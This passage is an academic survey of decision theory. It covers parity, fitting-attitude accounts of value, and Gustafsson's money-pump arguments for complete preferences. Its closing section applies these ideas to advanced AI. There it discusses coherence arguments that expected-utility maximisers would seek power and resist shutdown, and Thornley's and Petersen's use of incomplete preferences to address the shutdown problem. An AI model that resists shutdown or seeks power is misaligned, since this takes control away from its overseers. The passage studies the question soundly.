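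### Parity and fitting attitudes

The small-improvement argument also applies to how good things are, independently of anyone's preferences. Chang uses it to argue for a fourth value relation, parity, besides better, worse and equally good. Two things are on a par if they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Mozart and Michelangelo may be an example. Neither seems the better artist, and if a slightly improved Mozart would still not be better than Michelangelo, the two artists are not equally good either.

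To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are still comparable, Chang uses what she calls a chaining argument. She imagines a sculptor who is clearly worse than Mozart and improves little by little, one respect at a time, until they are as good as Michelangelo in every respect. If no single small improvement can make a comparable artist incomparable with Mozart, then Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, notes that if comparability is vague, this resembles the fallacious argument that a heap of sand can never stop being a heap if grains are removed one at a time. Chang restricts the argument to comparisons that involve balancing different respects, and argues separately that vagueness cannot explain parity away.

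Rabinowicz aims to show that parity is possible, using a fitting-attitude analysis of value, which explains value by the attitudes that things call for and goes back at least to Franz Brentano. On Rabinowicz's version, x is better than y if and only if rationality requires you to prefer x to y. This would be circular if preferring x simply meant judging it better, so in the 2008 paper Rabinowicz treats preferences as dispositions to choose. The paper develops a proposal by Joshua Gert, on which x and y are on a par when you may rationally prefer x to y and may also rationally prefer y to x.

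Rabinowicz models this with the set of all preference orderings that a rational person may have. Suppose there are just two such orderings of the trips. One ranks them C+, C, F, and the other F, C+, C. Both put C+ above C, so C+ is better than C. But F is last in one ordering and first in the other, so it is on a par with both C+ and C. The extra dollar therefore improves the California trip without making it better than the Florida trip.

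Both orderings in this example are complete. Someone who accepts the model can therefore agree that Florida and California are on a par and still hold that every rational traveller must rank them. The small-improvement argument may thus show that values are incomplete without showing that incomplete preferences are rationally permissible.

The model also allows a person to have a gap instead of preferring x, preferring y or being indifferent. Any combination of these four may be permissible as long as at least one is, which gives 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 15 basic value relations. Parity covers the four relations in which preferring x and preferring y are both permissible, whether or not indifference or a gap is also permissible. After objections to the 2008 model, Rabinowicz rebuilt it in *Value Relations Revisited* (2012) on how strongly a person favours each thing on its own, so that a preference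 is a difference between two degrees of favouring.

Swaps offer another way to increase the number of value relations. Rabinowicz keeps a short list of preference relations and distinguishes the preferences that rationality requires from those it merely permits. The swap framework adds new preference relations, which rationality could require. Gustafsson's licentiate thesis, *Essays on value, preference and freedom*, used swaps in this way to give a fitting-attitude analysis of new value relations.

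### Does every value relation have a matching preference?

In another 2013 article, Gustafsson argued that value relations and preference relations are symmetric, meaning that each value relation has a corresponding preference relation and vice versa. Better corresponds to preference, and equally good to indifference. If parity exists, there must also be a preference relation of parity, which Rabinowicz's model lacks. The two accounts differ only in the last row:

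| Value relation | Rabinowicz | Gustafsson |
|---|---|---|
| x is better than y | You must prefer x | You must prefer x |
| x and y are equally good | You must be indifferent | You must be indifferent |
| x and y are incomparable | You must have a gap | You must have a gap |
| x and y are on a par | You may prefer x, and you may prefer y instead | You must hold x and y preferentially on a par |

Rossi (2014), in *Sur la symétrie présumée entre valeurs et préférences*, sets out Gustafsson's two arguments. One is that any reason for or against parity between values is an equally good reason for or against parity between preferences. The small-improvement and chaining arguments, for example, can be restated in terms of the preferences that rationality requires. Gustafsson claims only that these arguments succeed for both kinds of parity or for neither, and takes no side on which.

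Rossi replies that this depends on what preferences are. If they are value judgements, symmetry follows easily, but the analysis becomes circular, because it explains parity as what holds when you must judge two things to be on a par. If preferences are differences in how strongly you favour things, Gustafsson has to explain what it means for two degrees of favouring to be on a par. Gustafsson had said that a fitting-attitude analysis does not have to explain preference relations, but Rossi answers that it does here, because the dispute is about whether a preference relation of parity exists.

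Gustafsson's other argument is that his account can also allow two people to rank Mozart and Michelangelo differently without either being irrational. Rationality requires both people to hold the artists "weakly" on a par, which he thinks someone can do while preferring one of them. Rossi (2015) raises a dilemma for this argument in *Value and Preference Relations*. If a person can hold two artists on a par and also prefer one, then the symmetry between attitudes and values fails, because two artists cannot be on a par when one is better. If nobody can have both attitudes at once, then anyone rationally required to hold the artists on a par must not prefer either, and the account cannot allow the two people to rank them differently.

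Essay IV can help with Rossi's demand for an explanation. Someone who would keep x if they had it, and keep y if they had that, has a definite attitude that is neither preference nor indifference and can be defined without any judgement about value. But someone with this attitude cannot prefer either option, since they would then swap the other for it. If parity between preferences is the heir's attitude to the watch and the violin, Gustafsson can say what parity is, but he must then deny that people may rationally prefer either of two things that are on a par.

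## The argument for complete preferences and its use in debates about AI agents

The money pump in Essay II works only on people whose preferences are complete, so in 2010 Gustafsson still needed a separate argument for completeness. Other philosophers had described money pumps for people with preferential gaps, but he objected that these were non-forcing, since a person with a gap could just as rationally stop halfway.

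In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) considered someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law and does not want to judge either to be at least as preferred as the other. This person may have a gap in their preferences, or their preferences may be complete but it is indeterminate which career they prefer. Gustafsson argued that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits gaps, but works if rationality requires completeness and permits only indeterminacy. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore deals with completeness before transitivity, and its argument for completeness uses none of the other three axioms of expected utility theory.

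### A money pump for people with gaps

Gustafsson stipulates that a gap between two options survives some slight worsening of at least one of them. He also makes a substantive assumption: if your gap between an apple and an orange survives a slightly worse apple, it also survives some slightly worse orange. Whatever makes the comparison perplexing should apply to both options. A possible exception is someone who cannot compare existing with never having existed, because there is no slightly worse way of never existing. Gustafsson sets this case aside because nobody could face never having existed as an outcome of their own choice.

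A trader who swaps your apple for an orange, and then the orange for a worse apple, is running a non-forcing money pump. The book calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump, and it goes back to Ruth Chang. Suppose the second apple is as good as the first but costs one cent, and you know both offers in advance. Neither swap seems irrational, but if you make both, you pay a cent for an apple you could have kept.

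To find the fault in the two swaps, Gustafsson adds the Principle of Rational Decomposition: if your beliefs and preferences are rational but a series of your choices is not, then at least one of those choices is irrational. Otherwise you would have done nothing wrong at any moment, and the requirement you violated could not have guided you away from the loss.

So one of the swaps must be irrational. By the time of the second swap, you can no longer get the free apple, and under Decision-Tree Separability only the options you can still reach matter. Losing the free apple therefore doesn't make the second swap irrational, so the first swap must be the irrational one. It is also the one to regret, because in making it you gave up something you preferred to what you ended up with.

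In 2016 Gustafsson thought that the first swap would be fine if you then kept the orange. The book withdraws this suggestion because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on what you actually do afterwards, when at most it can depend on what you expect to do. So the first swap is irrational whatever you do next.

This reasoning leads to a precaution principle. If you can have X, you should not give it up for a later choice between a soured X and some Y that you do not prefer to the soured X. People who follow the principle keep the apple and escape the Single-Souring Money Pump. However, they will also pay to avoid risky choices, and Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump exploits this. You again hold an apple and know all the offers in advance:

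1. You can pay one cent to keep the apple, which ends the offers.
2. If you refuse, you can pay two cents to keep the apple, which also ends the offers.
3. If you refuse again, you can swap the apple for an orange at no cost and leave.
4. If you refuse that too, you can swap the apple for an orange at a cost of one cent. Otherwise you keep the apple for free.

Suppose you still have a preferential gap between the fruits after all these small charges. At the fourth offer, you might keep the apple or pay for the orange. So if you refused the third offer, you could end up paying one cent for an orange, which is worse than getting it free, and you could not end up with anything you prefer to the free orange. You would therefore accept the third offer.

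That makes the second offer a choice between an apple for two cents and a free orange. You have no preference between them, so you might choose either. If you refuse the first offer, you could therefore end up paying two cents for the apple instead of one, and you could not get anything you prefer to the apple for one cent. So you pay the cent, although refusing all four offers would have left you with the apple for free.

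Given the precaution principle, this pump is forcing. As with the Upfront Money Pump, the proof does not assume that people stay rational after an irrational choice, and a longer series of offers can make the first payment ruinous.

It still seems odd to pay for protection against your own later choices. You could refuse the first offer and then not pay two cents. Gustafsson considers someone who is certain to follow a tie-breaking rule that avoids the loss. He replies that the derivation of the precaution principle does not depend on how certain you are about your later choices. A tie-breaking rule would block the argument only if breaking it later were irrational, which Decision-Tree Separability excludes. Anyone who thinks the cautious payment is absurd therefore has a reason to doubt either Decision-Tree Separability or the claim that later choices cannot affect whether an earlier one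 was rational.

If the argument succeeds, it requires only that people be disposed to rank any two options when needed, not that they form an opinion about every possible pair. Gustafsson compares this disposition to a calculator, which can work out any sum without storing a list of sums. He returned to the subject in 2025 with "A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness", published in *Theory and Decision*.

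### Sticking to a plan

Defenders of resolute choice think a rational agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and keeping to it. In the apple example, the agent would plan to refuse all four offers. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes several accounts of how such a plan could work.

On one account, you change your preferences to fit the plan. But if you have to give up your old preferences to avoid exploitation, that suggests they were irrational. Gustafsson writes that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". For the same reason, he is not troubled by evidence that real people do not let traders exploit them indefinitely, since people who revise their preferences have learned the lesson.

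On another account, adopting the plan makes you unable to depart from it, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Gustafsson answers that binding yourself in this way is an extra option that the original series of offers did not include. Anyone who adds it can also attach a penalty large enough to make it unattractive.

A subtler proposal is that you care about how you reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Mark Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about who gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Once Abigail has won the toss, the mother prefers to give her the treat, so an outcome that is no longer possible seems to matter. Gustafsson replies that the mother may rationally care about fairness, as the traveller may about cowardice, so giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from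 simply choosing her. He doesn't think you can rationally care in this way about having once made a plan, so a past plan doesn't make the outcome different.

The Conservative Approach, which Rabinowicz described in 1995, is the account that matters most for preferential gaps. Under this approach, people follow their plan unless they prefer to depart from it. Someone with cyclic preferences will come to prefer a departure, so the approach does not stop the Upfront Money Pump, but someone with a preferential gap need not come to prefer one. If rationality required people to follow the Conservative Approach, the argument from the precaution principle would fail.

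Gustafsson therefore asks what would be irrational about departing from the plan at the fourth offer. You had not planned to buy the orange for a cent, presumably because you could have had it for free. That option is now gone, and you do not prefer the apple. Buying the orange now makes your earlier refusal look foolish, but you cannot undo that refusal. This is a good reply to the claim that you *must* stick to the plan, but it is less effective against the claim that you may, since keeping the apple is not irrational either.

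Plans cannot help with an argument that involves only one choice. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) takes this route, using the goodness of lives rather than preferences. Suppose that being a lawyer and being a clarinettist are incomparable, even if the lawyer gets slightly more pay. A fair coin will decide the careers of two sisters under one of two schemes:

| | Heads | Tails |
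|---|---|---|
| Scheme 1 | Both become lawyers | Both become clarinettists |
| Scheme 2 | Anna becomes a slightly better-paid lawyer, Beth a clarinettist | Anna becomes a clarinettist, Beth a lawyer |

Under either scheme, each sister has an even chance of each career, but Scheme 2 gives Anna a better version of one of them. It is therefore better for Anna and no worse for Beth, so by the *ex ante* Pareto principle it is better overall. But neither possible result of Scheme 2 is better than either possible result of Scheme 1, because at least one sister always has an incomparable career. According to a principle called negative dominance, one lottery can be better than another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. The two principles contradict each other here, so anyone who thinks some lives are incomparable must give up one of them.

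### Do the arguments apply to advanced AI?

AI safety researchers have often appealed to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. If advanced AI agents do not follow dominated strategies, it seems to follow that they will maximise expected utility. Many people who accept this argument also expect such agents to seek power and resist being shut down.

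Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms, but it does not establish what happens to agents that violate them. Dutch book arguments concern agents who accept a sure loss, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's book comes closer to supporting the coherence argument. But Thornley points out that its conclusions rest on substantive assumptions that may be false, and that its arguments for the other axioms assume completeness.

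A commenter objected that theorems have assumptions too, and proved a small theorem about money pumps. If an agent has a price for every switch between possible worlds, and no series of switches can extract money from it, its preferences cannot form a cycle. The commenter acknowledged that giving the agent all those prices already assumes completeness. Thornley answered that the theorem excludes cycles but does not show that the agent maximises expected utility. The two agreed that an argument for AI risk also needs some reason to expect AI systems to have goals.

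Thornley's more important claim is that an agent with gaps can protect itself with the simple policy of never choosing an option it disprefers to one it has already turned down. In the example of the four offers, the agent will not pay two cents for the apple after refusing to pay one, and it will not pay a cent for an orange after refusing a free one. So it ends up with a free apple or a free orange, and never has to act against a preference.

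Thornley argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences in other cases either. If every later option were worse than one available now, an agent with foresight would take the better option now. The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, and Gustafsson's money-pump argument for that assumption relies on completeness.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) assumes less, only that no chain of preferences runs in a circle with a strict preference somewhere in it. Gustafsson's arguments against such circles apply even to people with incomplete preferences. The formal version of the policy is Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent considers the plans that are still acceptable and picks any that was not previously worse than another of them. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or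 forgoes a sure gain. The result holds for agents who use backward induction, even if they are uncertain about what will happen.

The work grew out of the shutdown problem, the difficulty of designing a capable AI agent that will let people turn it off. Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to solve this problem. John Wentworth and David Lorell had objected that incomplete preferences make agents follow dominated strategies. Petersen's theorems are meant to refute this claim.

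Even so, such an agent might gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls the trammelling concern. After swapping an apple for an orange, an agent that follows the rule will refuse to pay a cent to swap back, just like an agent that prefers oranges. Petersen replies that the agent chose a whole plan at the beginning, when other plans were equally acceptable. Similarly, a hungry and thirsty mule may start walking towards hay even though it cannot compare hay with water. We can then predict where it will end up, but that does not mean it preferred hay. For agents that do not know which choices are coming, Petersen proves that some gaps always remain in their behaviour, however many choices they face.

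A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* suggested that the proposal merely moves all the trammelling to the first step. To illustrate the worry, suppose a coin toss decides which of two choices an agent will face. On heads, it can have an apple and a cent, or an orange. On tails, it can have an apple, or an orange and a cent. Each choice on its own is between options with a gap, so the agent could pick either. But planning to take the orange on heads and the apple on tails would be a mistake, because the opposite plan offers the same even chance of each fruit, plus a cent either way. So the agent must coordinate choices it could otherwise make freely, and every further choice of this kind adds to what it must settle in advance. This still doesn't require it to prefer either fruit, since always taking the apple and always taking the orange are both acceptable plans. Gustafsson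 now works on how agents with gaps should compare gambles, as in Francis and Gustafsson (2025), *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.

Thornley's and Petersen's rules both make past options relevant to present choices, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites them as grounds for rejecting Decision-Tree Separability. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that Gustafsson's agents seem to have no memory. But separability does not require forgetting. An agent may remember the free apple and still have no reason to let it affect a choice in which the apple is no longer available.

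This is also Gustafsson's best reply to Thornley. Thornley's policy closely resembles the Conservative Approach and faces the same question about the fourth offer: why would it be irrational to buy the orange for a cent if the agent does not prefer keeping the apple? If it would not be irrational, the precaution principle stands, and it was irrational to refuse the first offer. Gustafsson can accept that an agent following Thornley's policy never loses money and still call its preferences irrational, because in his view rationality does not depend on what the agent goes on to do.

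That reply concerns what rationality requires, but the coherence argument is a prediction about what advanced AI agents will be like. If an agent reliably follows its policy, it matters little to the prediction whether breaking the policy would be irrational. Money pumps put no pressure on an agent to remove gaps in its preferences if it never loses anything by having them. So Thornley's objection seems to succeed against the prediction even if Gustafsson is right about rationality.

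Advanced agents might still have complete preferences for other reasons. Having several goals does not by itself make an agent's preferences incomplete. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a consumer who cares about both apples and oranges but is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven. Incommensurability arises only if the agent's preferences over such bundles are incomplete.

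The way developers collect data may also favour completeness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that the people whose judgements developers use to align AI systems generally have to prefer one of two alternatives and cannot call them incomparable. A fully rational person forced to answer this way may look less than rational. The paper concludes that alignment methods should drop the assumption of completeness.
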